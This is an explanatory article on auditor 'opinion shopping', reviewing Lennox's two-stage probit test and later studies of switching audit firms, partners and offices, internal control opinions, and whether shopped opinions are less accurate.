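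Switches made for other reasons further reduce the average improvement in opinions. Lennox classed 142 of 828 dismissals as opinion shopping. In those cases, the predicted chance of a modified opinion was about 18 percentage points lower with a new auditor than with the old one. In the other 686, it was 1.7 points higher. Across all 828 dismissals, the average chance fell by less than two points, equivalent to about 14 fewer modified opinions. In a study of 100 switches, the expected difference would be one or two modified opinions.

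Lennox put a dismissal in the shopping group whenever his model predicted a better opinion from a new auditor, so that group was certain to show an improvement. The 18 points are therefore not independent evidence that these companies were shopping. But the calculation does show how a sizeable gain for one company in six can have almost no effect on the average.

The early results are still evidence against the simpler claim that a company can routinely get rid of a modified opinion by changing auditors. If most companies that switched after a modified opinion had found an auditor willing to drop it, even a rough comparison should have shown that.

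The early American studies might also have been right about the United States, where stricter disclosure rules could have made opinion shopping less attractive than in Britain. SEC registrants had to disclose auditor changes promptly, along with any disagreements and recent modified opinions, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditor. Lennox tested this by applying his British study's method to American companies. He found opinion shopping there as well, which suggests that the earlier studies missed it because of their design.

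## Predicting the opinion the company would otherwise have received

Lennox estimates the opinion that a company that switched auditors would have received from its old auditor on the same accounts, based on companies in similar condition that did not switch. For a company that kept its auditor, Lennox estimates the opinion a new auditor would have given, based on similar companies that did switch.

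Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, developed the method with British data. He predicted the opinions companies would have received if those that switched auditors had stayed and those that stayed had switched. The predicted opinions were less favourable than the actual ones, so he concluded that British companies were shopping successfully. Lennox (1998), in the earlier *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers used auditor changes to avoid qualified reports between 1987 and 1994.

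His American study, a working paper from 2002, covers 1996 to 1998 and has two stages. The first estimates the opinion each company could expect from its current auditor and from a new one. The second tests whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when they could expect a better opinion from a new one.

### How a probit model works

Both stages use a probit model, like the one behind the estimate of how strongly opinions repeat. Each company's score starts from a constant, and each of its characteristics raises or lowers it. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, −1 means about 16%, −2 about 2%, and +1 about 84%. The same change in score changes the chance more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Adding half a point raises a 50% chance to 69%, but a 2% chance only to about 6%.

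The model's coefficients are the amounts that each characteristic adds or subtracts. A computer finds the coefficients that make the opinions in the sample as likely as possible.

The model can be read as describing an auditor's hidden concern about a client. The score is the part of this concern that a researcher can predict from public data, and a random remainder represents everything else, such as a conversation with the client's bank. The auditor modifies the opinion if the two add up to more than zero.

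### Estimating both opinions

The first equation, with the time and company labels simplified, is:

M(t) = γ₀ + γ₁M(t−1) + γ₂X + γ₃D + γ₄[D × M(t−1)] + γ₅[D × X] + v

M(t) is this year's opinion and M(t−1) is last year's, each coded 1 if modified and 0 if clean. D is 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and a new one gave this year's opinion, and 0 if the company kept its auditor. X stands for the company's profitability, liquidity (current assets divided by current liabilities), debt, size, growth, any default on its bonds, and book-to-market ratio, which tends to be high when investors see poor prospects. v is what these variables leave unexplained.

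The three terms containing D describe how new auditors differ from incumbents. If γ₃, γ₄ and γ₅ were all zero, a company could expect the same opinion from either auditor and would have nothing to gain by shopping.

Some of the financial ratios were extreme. One company's loss was 452 times its total assets. Lennox therefore replaced each ratio with the company's rank in that year's sample, on a scale from just above 0 to just below 1. He also found no statistically significant sign that new auditors weighed a client's finances differently from incumbents, so his final version leaves out D × X. With his estimates filled in, the score is:

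−0.41 + 2.07 × M(t−1) − 1.98 × profitability − 1.06 × liquidity + 0.36 × debt + 1.03 × default − 1.60 × size − 0.34 × growth + 0.31 × book-to-market + 0.17 × D − 0.85 × [D × M(t−1)]

The last two terms give the estimated effect of a new auditor. After a clean opinion, M(t−1) is 0, so a new auditor adds 0.17 to the score. After a modified opinion, both terms apply and the score changes by 0.17 − 0.85 = −0.68. Compared with incumbents, new auditors were therefore slightly more likely to issue a modified opinion if the previous one was clean, and much less likely if it was modified.

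Take an invented company that is somewhat weak but not in default. It ranks at 0.3 for profitability, liquidity and size, 0.7 for debt, 0.4 for growth and 0.6 for book-to-market. If it had a clean opinion last year and keeps its auditor, its score is:

−0.41 − 0.594 − 0.318 + 0.252 − 0.48 − 0.136 + 0.186 = −1.50

The other scores follow from adding 2.07 for a modified opinion last year, and 0.17 or −0.68 for a new auditor.

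| Last year's opinion | Score with same auditor | Chance of modified opinion | Score with new auditor | Chance of modified opinion | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.50 | 6.7% | −1.33 | 9.2% | 2.5 points worse |
| Modified | 0.57 | 71.6% | −0.11 | 45.6% | 26 points better |

The effect of switching auditors depends on how likely the company is to receive a modified opinion from its current auditor. If its last opinion was modified, switching would cut a 90% chance to 73% and a 30% chance to 11%. The largest possible reduction is about 27 points, for a company with a 63% chance under its current auditor. If its last opinion was clean, switching would raise a 1% chance of a modified opinion to 1.6% and a 20% chance to 25%.

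The estimate of −0.85 is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.16, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate of 0.17 is much less certain and only just significant at the 5% level. The data therefore give good evidence that new auditors repeated modified opinions less often, but weak evidence that they were stricter with companies that had clean opinions.

### Relating the gap to dismissals

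The second equation tests whether companies acted on this difference:

D = θ₀ + θ₁[P(M⁰ = 1) − P(M¹ = 1)] + θ₂Z + u

P(M⁰ = 1) is the predicted chance of a modified opinion if the company keeps its auditor, and P(M¹ = 1) is the predicted chance if it hires a new one. The term in brackets is the predicted gain from switching. Z represents other reasons a company might dismiss its auditor, including its size, profitability, debt and rapid growth, and u is the error term. A positive θ₁ means companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when they had more to gain from switching.

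Lennox estimated θ₁ at 1.75, with a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 6.62, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. His equation gives the invented company about a 6% chance of dismissing its auditor after a clean opinion and about a 14% chance after a modified one, with the same finances in both cases.

### How many dismissals looked like shopping

The American sample has 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which the company kept its auditor. Lennox checked each auditor change against the company's filing and dropped resignations, changes by mutual agreement, and cases in which the company and auditor disagreed about who had ended the relationship. He treated companies whose audit firms merged as having kept the same auditor. These choices make the sample cleaner, but dropping resignations also removes any auditor who resigned under pressure from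 a client that wanted a better opinion.

The 142 dismissals that he classed as shopping, because his model predicted a better opinion from a new auditor, were 17.1% of the total. Their average predicted gain was 17.99 percentage points, against −1.73 points for the other 686. Converting the points into opinions gives:

- 142 × 17.99% = 25.5 fewer modified opinions among the shopping dismissals
- 686 × 1.73% = 11.9 more modified opinions among the others
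- 25.5 − 11.9 = 13.7 fewer overall (after rounding), or 1.65 points for each of the 828 dismissals

Lennox attributes the small average to these offsetting effects, but the losses cancel slightly less than half of the gains. Most of the drop from 18 points to under two comes from averaging the 142 companies with 686 others.

The label "shopping" is stronger than the calculation supports. In the final equation, every company with a modified opinion last year has a predicted gain from switching auditors, and every company with a clean one has a predicted loss. The company's finances affect only the size of the gain or loss. The 142 shopping dismissals are therefore all the dismissals that followed a modified opinion, which make up 17.1% of all dismissals.

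This makes the 17% figure a poor estimate of how common opinion shopping was. It is too high if some companies left after a modified opinion for other reasons, such as a lower fee or a bad relationship with the audit partner, and too low if some companies with clean opinions left because they expected their first warning. Lennox's classification misses the companies with clean opinions, as does the before-and-after comparison. It would have missed Overstock if the company had been in the sample. PwC had given Overstock a clean opinion on the 2008 accounts, so the equation would have predicted a slightly worse opinion from a new auditor and classed the dismissal of Grant Thornton as ordinary.

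The 17% is also a share of dismissals, not of companies. Choi's team later classified 57% of the companies in their sample as shoppers, according to the American Accounting Association's summary. The two figures are not comparable, because a company can count as a shopper in the later work without changing auditor.

Most companies with a predicted gain from switching auditors did not switch. Lennox's sample includes 1,321 modified opinions in the current year. If a similar number of companies received one the year before, about 11% of them dismissed their auditor, compared with about 4% of companies with clean opinions. Roughly nine in ten kept an auditor who, according to the model, was more likely than a new one to modify their next opinion. Some may have thought switching was too expensive or feared that investors would see it as a bad sign. Others may have doubted that a new auditor would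 be more lenient, which would be reasonable if the predicted gain is partly an artefact of the method.

### Dismissals close to the year-end

The shopping dismissals happened later in the financial year. The median company in that group dismissed its auditor 28 days before the end of the year that the new auditor would report on, compared with 85 days for the others. For a year ending on 31 December, those dismissals would fall on 3 December and 7 October. The averages were 49 and 105 days, and both differences were statistically significant.

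Lennox offers three possible reasons why companies change auditors late. A company may wait until it is fairly sure that its auditor will give a bad opinion, it may want to leave the new auditor little time to find problems, or it may need longer to find a firm willing to accept its accounts. He suggests that banning late changes would make all three harder.

The dates are useful evidence because the model did not use them. But the shopping group consists of companies with modified opinions, so many of them are in financial trouble and may do everything late. A company that spent the summer negotiating with its bank may not replace its auditor until December. Lennox cites Schwartz and Soo (1996), who argued that companies changing auditor late in the year do so for negative reasons and then take longer to report. This pattern fits ordinary distress as well as it fits opinion shopping. Comparing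 early and late dismissals among equally distressed companies would better separate the two explanations.

Lennox also found that audit committees were less likely to approve the shopping dismissals, which suggests that some directors thought them improper.

### Leaving after a modified opinion for other reasons

The test requires companies to be more likely to dismiss their auditor after receiving a modified opinion, and new auditors to be less likely than incumbents to repeat one. Chow and Rice had already reported the first pattern in 1982. The second was a new finding in Lennox's American study.

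The second equation cannot show that the expected gain caused the dismissals. It has no separate term for last year's opinion, so anything that makes companies leave their auditors after a modified opinion will increase θ₁. Suppose that managers with modified opinions dismiss their auditors out of anger, without considering what the next auditor will decide. If new auditors happen to repeat fewer modified opinions, θ₁ will still be positive, and the test will indicate shopping.

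The size of the predicted gain could help show whether companies switch auditors out of anger or to get a better opinion. Among companies with modified opinions, the gain from switching is about 27 points for those with a 63% chance of another one, but only 12 points for those at 95% and 8 points for those at 10%. If companies are shopping for opinions, those in the middle of this range should switch most often because they have the most to gain. There is no reason to expect that pattern if they switch out of anger. Researchers could look for it by limiting the test to companies with modified opinions, but that group has only 142 dismissals, so the results might be too imprecise to be conclusive.

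The test still has some value because it could have produced evidence against opinion shopping. If new auditors had been stricter than incumbents after modified opinions, the same departures would have produced a negative θ₁. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* describes the research on avoiding modified opinions as failing to find successful shopping. That is a fair description of the before-and-after studies, but it leaves out Lennox's results, which suggest shopping but don't prove it.

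### Whether new auditors are really more lenient

A more serious problem is that the first stage estimates how new auditors behave only from companies that chose to switch, then uses the result to predict what would have happened to companies that stayed if they had switched. This works if the two groups are alike apart from the characteristics in X. But the theory Lennox is testing implies that they are not, since companies that can find a lenient auditor should be the ones that switch.

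In that case, the −0.68 reflects the auditors that switching companies managed to find. It overstates what the companies that stayed could have expected from switching, because some of them may have looked for a lenient firm and failed. The predicted opinions for companies that stayed would then be too favourable, which may be why so many seem to have passed up an easy gain. The companies that switched could still have been shopping for opinions.

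Recovery that the financial ratios do not capture is a greater threat, because it could make new auditors look lenient when they are not. In an invented example, 100 companies all had modified opinions last year, and 20 of them have since arranged new funding that does not yet appear in their accounts. Every auditor uses the same standard and gives a modified opinion to 20% of the funded companies and 80% of the others. Twelve of the funded companies change auditor because their new lenders want a better-known firm, and eight of the others change for unrelated reasons.

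| | Funded | Not funded | Expected modified opinions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed auditor | 12 | 8 | 2.4 + 6.4 = 8.8 of 20 | 44% |
| Kept auditor | 8 | 72 | 1.6 + 57.6 = 59.2 of 80 | 74% |

A researcher who cannot see the funding would find a 30-point advantage from changing auditor, even though none of it comes from leniency. The advantage in the earlier example was slightly smaller, at 26 points.

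Financial trouble that the ratios miss would create the opposite error. If companies that are running out of cash change auditors to save money, the new auditors will have weaker clients than the ratios suggest and will look stricter than they are, which could hide real opinion shopping. Nobody can tell from the published estimates which error is larger.

The two remainders, v and u, may be related, because factors the researcher cannot observe may affect both the opinion a company receives and its decision to dismiss the auditor. Lennox estimates the two equations as separate probit models and, in the first, treats the dismissal as unrelated to v. Using predicted rather than actual opinions in the second stage does not solve this, because the predictions carry over any error from the first.

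New auditors' lack of information could also explain the results. In the American estimates, a modified opinion last year adds 2.07 to the score if the company keeps its auditor, but only 1.22 if it switches. The old auditor may know about a disputed contract or a nervous lender that a new one has not yet discovered, so the new auditor would have fewer reasons to repeat the warning. It might also issue more unexpected warnings to companies with previously clean opinions, because it would know less about why the old auditor was satisfied. This would explain both the −0.68 for companies with modified opinions and the 0.17 for those with clean ones, whereas leniency explains only the −0.68.

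Lennox's 1998 paper supports this explanation. It found that auditor changes made audit reports less accurate by replacing established auditors with less well-informed ones, and that managers used the changes to avoid qualified reports. These findings are compatible because a company can benefit from an auditor's ignorance as easily as from its leniency. A late dismissal would help the company by leaving the new auditor less time to learn. Regulators would need a different remedy for ignorance, since punishing auditors for giving in to clients would do little about auditors who never found the problem.

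A new auditor's more favourable opinion might also be right. Some incumbents may repeat a warning out of habit after a company has recovered, which gives the company a good reason to leave. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) adapts Lennox's framework to companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm, and accepts that shopping in this sense may have either an informational or an opportunistic motive. The framework detects companies that end up with the more favourable auditor, but it cannot be used to determine whether the favourable opinion was wrong.

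### What the robustness checks settle

Lennox varied many of the choices behind his American estimates, including how he classified the opinions. He had coded 82 opinions as modified even though the auditor's extra paragraph was neither clearly harmless nor clearly bad news, for example because it mentioned a proposed merger or the death of a chief executive. Dropping these cases or coding them as clean did not change his conclusions, which is unsurprising because these cases made up only 0.43% of the sample. Dropping opinions that mentioned a voluntary change of accounting principles did not change his conclusions either.

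Other checks show that the results do not depend on the book-to-market ratio or on differences between industries and years. The standard errors also account for companies that appear in more than one year, which could otherwise make the estimates look more certain than they were. These checks make it unlikely that coding decisions or a few unusual industries produced the findings.

Lennox's most relevant check dealt with companies that changed auditor to save money. He could not measure directly how many did, because companies did not have to disclose audit fees in those years. But 163 of the 828 companies gave a reason for the dismissal, and the most common, in 55 cases, was a lower fee. When he removed all 163, θ₁ was 1.67, almost the same as before. He also found no significant correlation between the predicted gain and whether a company gave a reason, and concluded that other motives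 for dismissal had not distorted the estimate.

The check does not support a conclusion this strong. It shows that companies with a stated reason did not drive the result, but it cannot rule out other motives among the remaining 665, which gave no reason. Some of them surely left for a lower fee too.

None of these checks deals with hidden recovery or with the fact that companies choose whether to switch. Adding more financial ratios would help only if the important differences between companies appear in their accounts. A refinancing agreed in January, for example, will not appear in ratios calculated at the end of December. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a long series of Spanish data and also found successful shopping when companies changed audit firm. This makes it less likely that the British and American results were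 peculiar to their samples, but a bias built into the method could appear in all three countries.

Better evidence would come from companies that had to change auditor for reasons unrelated to their own condition. The clients BF Borgers left behind when it collapsed are a possible example. If new auditors repeated fewer modified opinions even for companies forced to switch, hidden recovery could not be the main explanation, because recovery had not prompted the change. The comparison would still be flawed, because these companies could shop when they chose their next auditor, and a failed audit firm's old opinions may be a poor guide to what a competent incumbent would have decided.

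## Shopping for a partner, an office or an internal control opinion

A company can sometimes get a different judgement from its current audit firm, because partners and offices within one firm do not all apply the same standard. It can also shop for opinions other than the one on its accounts, mainly the one on its internal controls. Researchers have looked for both practices with Lennox's two-stage test, replacing the change of audit firm with a change of partner or office, or the opinion on the accounts with the opinion on controls.

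### Changing the partner

The engagement partner runs the audit and has the main say over the opinion. A client that expects a bad opinion can ask the firm to put someone else in charge. The firm may refuse, or may send a partner who is just as strict, so the client has less control over who gets the job than it has when choosing a new firm. But firms can give in to pressure, as Arthur Andersen did when Enron's managers pushed it to take Carl Bass off their account because he had questioned some of the company's accounting. Bass belonged to the small group of experts who set Andersen's position on difficult accounting issues.

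Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, cite the Enron case and test for the same behaviour in China, using 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012. Chinese engagement partners must sign the audit report, so the researchers could see when one left before reaching the term limit. They found that companies did obtain better opinions by changing partners. This was more likely when the client was economically important to the audit firm, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Liability may explain the second result, since members of a partnership usually have more of their own money at risk if an audit goes wrong.

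An early version of the paper, *Stealth Opinion Shopping?*, also linked the practice to smaller audit firms. In another early version, Chen and colleagues found that audit firms were more likely to replace the junior partner running the engagement than the senior partner reviewing it.

The published paper compares the records of outgoing and incoming partners. Where a company's opinion improved after the change, the new partner had a significantly stronger tendency to give clean opinions than the old one. This is some evidence against hidden recovery, because an improvement in one client's finances would not give its new partner a lenient record. But lenient partners would be overrepresented in this group even if clients had no influence over which partner they got. Suppose an audit firm assigns new partners at random, with ten companies getting lenient partners and ten getting strict ones.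 If the lenient partners drop six warnings and the strict ones drop two, lenient partners account for six of the eight improved opinions. The comparison therefore suggests that the partner affects the opinion, but it does not suggest that the client chose the partner.

Successful shoppers also had significantly lower earnings quality, meaning their reported profits were less reliable. This is more consistent with a partner giving in to a client than with an honest disagreement.

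### Why Spain gave a different result

Garcia Osma and colleagues' Spanish results on changes of audit firm agree with Lennox's, but they found no successful shopping through changes of partner. In their 2016 working paper, they instead associated voluntary partner changes with a "fresh eyes" effect, in which a new partner looks at the client without the old one's habits and assumptions. The effect disappeared once partner rotation became mandatory. If novelty alone had produced the effect, it should have survived, because a partner appointed under mandatory rotation is just as new. Perhaps Spanish audit firms had been using voluntary changes to replace partners who had grown too close to a client.

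The most likely reason the results from China conflict with the others is that partners in the same firm differed more there. Chen and colleagues chose China partly because its audit firms generally had weak quality control, and they cite Gul, Wu and Yang (2013), who found that quality varied significantly between individual partners. Changing partner helps a client only if the new one has a higher threshold for issuing a warning, and strong central review would leave little difference between them. Chinese auditors also faced fierce competition for clients and little risk of being sued, so their firms had less reason to refuse a request for a new partner.

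This explanation is plausible but untested. Confirming it would require comparing partners within the same firms in both countries. Garcia Osma and colleagues argue more generally that the market conditions that encourage or deter shopping may differ between the firm level and the partner level.

Despite the Spanish result, clients may still have wanted to change partners. The 2022 paper suggests that companies may prefer to shop at the partner level, and the working paper found that they were more likely to change firm after earlier attempts to shop had failed. An audit firm that holds its partners to one standard may therefore protect its opinions but lose some clients.

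### Changing the office

Large audit firms write their audit plans nationally, but partners in each local office apply them using their own judgement and experience. Chen, Francis and Hou found that US companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving between offices of the same firm. An earlier version, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, used data from 2000 to 2015, and the 2019 version extends the data to 2017. *Yu Hou CV* (2022) still listed the study as a working manuscript.

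The earlier version found a stronger effect when the move involved larger offices, offices that specialised in the client's industry, or offices in the same metropolitan area. The last result matters because a company that stays in the same area usually lacks an ordinary reason to change office, such as moving its headquarters to another city.

Unlike the Chinese partner study, the office study concludes that the shopping was mostly honest. Companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, which had the best case for a clean opinion, succeeded more often. Successful shoppers also tended to choose offices with few Type I errors, and they later had higher earnings quality than unsuccessful shoppers. In *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, an article from Smith School of Business, Hou gives the example of a financial institution in Alberta that chose a Toronto auditor because its manager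 expected more expertise there.

The Type I result is the weakest part of this argument. An office that issues few warnings also makes few Type I errors, so a company looking for leniency would choose the same office as one looking for accuracy. The low bankruptcy risk and better later earnings are more convincing, because a company hiding serious trouble should not show either.

### What investors can see of these changes

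A US company that changes audit firm must report it to the SEC within days, and Hou notes that its share price can fall significantly. A company that moves to another office of the same firm doesn't have to give such notice, so it can switch, in Hou's words, "under the radar". Investors could spot the move by comparing the city named on this year's audit report with last year's, but they would find no explanation for it. Hou thinks regulators should require companies to disclose these moves.

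Changes of partner were even harder to see in the United States during most of the years these studies cover, because audit reports gave only the firm's name. When the PCAOB proposed naming the engagement partner, it argued that investors could then ask management why last year's partner had been replaced, and that clients would be less likely to press a firm to remove one. US audit firms have named the partner in a public filing since 2017. The PCAOB had also suggested a special report whenever a firm replaced a partner for reasons other than mandatory rotation. Without that report, an investor who sees a new name has to work out whether rotation explains the change.

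### Shopping for an internal control opinion

An auditor who finds a flaw in a company's controls has to decide how serious it is. A material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, which is public. A "significant deficiency" is less severe, and the auditor reports it only to management and the audit committee. Suppose one employee can both add a supplier to the payment system and approve its invoices. One auditor may call this a material weakness, while another may call it a significant deficiency because they expect a manager's monthly review to catch any large error. A company that shops for the second auditor keeps the flaw out of public view.

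Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, studied 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011. Every company began the year with a Big Four auditor. Companies dismissed their auditors 322 times, and in 197 of those cases they hired another Big Four firm. About 4% of the opinions on controls were adverse. As in Lennox's study, new auditors were less likely than incumbents to repeat last year's bad opinion. An adverse opinion the year before added 1.19 to the score if the company kept its auditor, but 0.59 if it changed.

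The table uses the published second-stage coefficients to estimate the chance that a company would dismiss its auditor if it could cut its risk of an adverse opinion by 20 percentage points. The starting rates are averages for the whole sample, so the figures are illustrations rather than results from the paper.

| Dismissals | Chance with nothing to gain | Chance with 20 points to gain |
|---|---|---|
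| All | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| All, in more competitive markets | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All, in less competitive markets | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| First half of the year | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Second half of the year | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Few companies had this much to gain. For three-quarters of the sample, the model predicted either a gain of less than 0.3 points or a loss.

The main rival explanation is that a company with an adverse opinion may hire a new finance chief, fix its controls and change auditor as part of the same clean-up. Newton and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ettredge and others, which found that companies dismissing their auditor after an adverse control opinion tended to choose higher-quality replacements. Their own first-stage estimates also give this explanation slight support. New auditors gave fewer adverse opinions than expected to companies that had recently changed their chief executive or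 finance chief, which would make sense if the new managers had fixed the problems.

The first stage also estimates around thirty separate differences between new auditors and incumbents, even though new auditors issued only about 35 to 40 adverse opinions, according to a rough calculation from the published correlations. Some of those estimates probably reflect peculiarities of a few companies.

Newton and colleagues also tested for going-concern shopping and found no statistically significant evidence of it, although they found it in data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They suggest that companies now care more about the control opinion, because investors can often predict a going-concern warning from poor results or missed debt payments but cannot see weak controls from outside. These results don't establish that going-concern shopping had stopped. The coefficient for going-concern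 shopping was −0.80, close to the −0.90 for control opinions, but it was much less precise because under 1% of these large companies had received a going-concern warning. The office study, which covers many of the same years, found companies avoiding such warnings.

### Competition and late dismissals

Newton and colleagues measured competition within each metropolitan area. One measure was the gap between the incumbent auditor's share of local audit fees and that of its closest rival. If the incumbent has 30% of the fees and the nearest rival has 28%, the client can threaten to switch to a close substitute. A second measure was the same gap within the client's industry, and a third, the Herfindahl index, measured how far a few firms dominated the area.

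On all three measures, companies acted on the predicted gain in more competitive markets but showed no significant sign of doing so in less competitive ones. This difference appeared when the researchers measured the gain as a change in probability. When they used the change in the underlying score instead, they found shopping in both kinds of market. Probability is the better measure of a company's potential gain because even a large change in score barely alters a risk that is already close to zero.

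Moves between Big Four firms provide weaker evidence. When the researchers excluded companies that moved to smaller firms, the predicted change in probability no longer had a significant effect on dismissals in the remaining sample as a whole. The results therefore depend heavily on the 125 companies that left the Big Four.

The timing result is stronger. Only 85 of the dismissals were in the second half of the financial year, but the predicted gain had a significant effect on them in every version of the test. Auditors usually settle the control opinion late in the year or after it ends, so a company that dismisses its auditor early in the year can rarely know what opinion it would avoid. Of the companies that dismissed their auditor late, 54% moved to a mid-sized or small firm, compared with 33% of those that dismissed theirs early. Investors could have seen both the date of the dismissal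 and the name of the new firm. Hong Kong's audit regulator, AFRC (2023), calls late auditor resignations "red flags", partly because a company may use the change to get a more favourable opinion.

However, a late change does not reliably bring a clean report. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (2023) covers US auditor changes from 2003 to 2017, about 10% of which came during year-end audit work. The companies that switched during this work were riskier than others that changed auditor, and more likely to receive a going-concern opinion and announce a restatement in their first year with the new firm. As with Lennox's late dismissals, ordinary financial distress could explain the pattern.

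Shopping might explain why some companies with faulty accounts had clean control opinions. The sample includes 1,124 company-years in which no material weakness was reported but the company later restated that year's accounts, and Newton and colleagues found significant evidence of shopping in this group. They found no increase in shopping between 2005–2007 and 2008–2011, so shopping probably does not explain why reported weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 141 in 2011.

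Companies can also shop for an internal control opinion by changing audit partners. *Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* finds that Chinese companies did this successfully, and that the practice was associated with lower earnings quality and more "tunnelling", in which controlling shareholders move a company's money or assets to themselves.

### When investors are optimistic

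Amin, Eshleman and Guo (2021), in *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*, found that when investors were generally optimistic, companies were more likely to shop for control opinions and to leave a Big Four auditor for a smaller firm. Companies that shopped had a higher risk of material restatements and paid higher audit fees. Choi and colleagues would expect this combination if auditors were compromising their independence. The restatements suggest that at least some of the accounts were wrong, though the higher fees could also be what an honest auditor charges a riskier client.

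Investors could see when a company changed audit firms, but they punished shopping less when sentiment was high. The increase in shopping was concentrated among companies with few institutional shareholders. These shareholders, such as pension funds and asset managers, have the staff to ask why an auditor has left.

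## Whether shopped opinions are less accurate

A clean opinion from a new auditor may correct an overly strict warning or hide a real problem. The published report looks the same in both cases, so researchers look at what happens to the company afterward.

The clearest sign of a mistake is a bankruptcy without a prior going-concern warning, a Type II error. The share of bankrupt companies that had received a warning beforehand was 40% before Enron's collapse and 70% after it, according to a 2005 study by Geiger and others cited in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024). Survival after a warning is weaker evidence of a mistake, because only about 10% of companies with a warning file for bankruptcy within a year, according to 1990s research cited in *There's No Place Like Home*.

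A high rate of Type II errors does not prove that an auditor is inaccurate. Suppose two auditors who judge risk equally well assess the same 300 companies. A hundred have a 20% chance of failing, a hundred have a 40% chance, and a hundred have a 60% chance, so 120 fail. One auditor issues a warning when the chance of failure is above 30%, and the other when it is above 50%.

| | Warns above 30% | Warns above 50% |
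|---|---|---|
| Failures without a warning | 20 of 120 (17%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Survivors with a warning | 100 of 180 (56%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Total errors | 120 | 100 |

The more lenient auditor misses three times as many failures but makes fewer errors overall. Type II errors alone therefore can't show whether a company switched auditors to get a different view or to get one whose independence was impaired. Restatements and unusual accruals help distinguish the two, because an auditor's threshold for issuing a going-concern warning doesn't directly affect whether the year's profit is right.

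### Distressed companies that shopped

Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, used Lennox's method to identify shoppers among distressed US companies and found that they avoided going-concern opinions. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), the sample had 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies, each with a loss or negative operating cash flow. Only 16% of the shoppers received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. Among the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

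These shoppers include companies that kept their auditor. Chung and colleagues found the higher Type II error rate only among shoppers that switched. Restatements followed the same pattern, with shoppers that stayed no more likely to restate than companies that had not shopped.

The bankruptcy percentages probably overstate the effect of shopping. If the 142 companies had the same proportion of shoppers as the whole sample, about 36 of 81 shoppers and 12 of 61 non-shoppers failed after a clean opinion. At a typical switching rate of 8%, about 11 of the 142 would have changed auditor. Even if all 11 were shoppers with clean opinions, 25 of the remaining 70 shoppers (36%) would have failed after a clean opinion, nearly twice the rate for non-shoppers. Failing companies may switch more often, but companies that kept their auditor probably account for much of the gap. The study did not find that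 keeping an auditor in order to shop led to more errors, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the companies' condition.

### Did most companies shop?

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that "most companies in the study sample" engaged in opinion shopping. This was based on an estimate that 57% of the sample were shoppers, which depends heavily on counting companies that kept their auditor. With 8% of companies changing auditor each year, switches could account for at most 8 of the 57 percentage points.

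A similar figure could arise without any shopping. Suppose 1,000 companies ignore audit opinions when choosing an auditor, and the model predicts that 580 would get a better opinion by staying and 420 by switching. If 8% of each group switch for unrelated reasons, 534 of the first group stay and 34 of the second switch. The method would count all 568 of these companies, or 57% of the total, as shoppers.

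The evidence of shopping comes from testing whether companies switch auditors more often when they have more to gain, not from the size of the group labelled as shoppers. A more accurate headline would have been that most companies had the auditor that the model predicted would give them the better opinion, though many of them may never have considered another auditor.

The method is more useful for comparing periods, since inertia affects every period. *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients’ Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) compared 2001 with 2004 and 2005 and found less shopping after the Act. The 2019 study covered more years and found that shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, then returned to its earlier level.

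### Accruals, restatements and fees after a switch

The 2014 working paper by Choi and colleagues comes from the same team but covers a wider range of companies, with 30,333 company-years from 2004 to 2012 and 2,524 auditor changes. It excludes financial companies and utilities but includes other companies whether or not they are distressed. It counts only switches as shopping, and it examines accruals, restatements and fees rather than Type II errors.

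The team classed 1,004 of the auditor changes (40%) as shopping, but few of these companies lost a warning.

| Opinion before and after the change | Shopping switches | Other switches |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then clean | 83 | 16 |
| Warning both years | 379 | 76 |
| Clean, then warning | 95 | 122 |
| Clean both years | 447 | 1,306 |
| Total | 1,004 | 1,520 |

In the paper, 8.3% of the shopping switchers went from a warning to a clean opinion, compared with 1.1% of the other switchers. But far more of the shopping switchers started with a warning. Among companies that started with one, 18% of the shopping switchers lost it, as did 17% of the other switchers and 16% of the companies that kept their auditor. Evidence for any larger benefit from switching therefore depends on the model's estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

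Discretionary accruals were larger after a shopping switch than after other switches, by 4.9% of the company's total assets. Choi and colleagues describe this as a 122% increase, using a calculated baseline of 4% of assets. The average in their sample was 15%, so the difference was about a third of the usual level. The difference was larger for accruals that reduced profit (7.6%) than for those that raised it (3.1%), although a manager trying to make a company look healthy would normally want to raise profit. Choi and colleagues suggest that these companies took excessive losses at once, a practice known as a "big bath", but a failing company may simply have more assets to write down.

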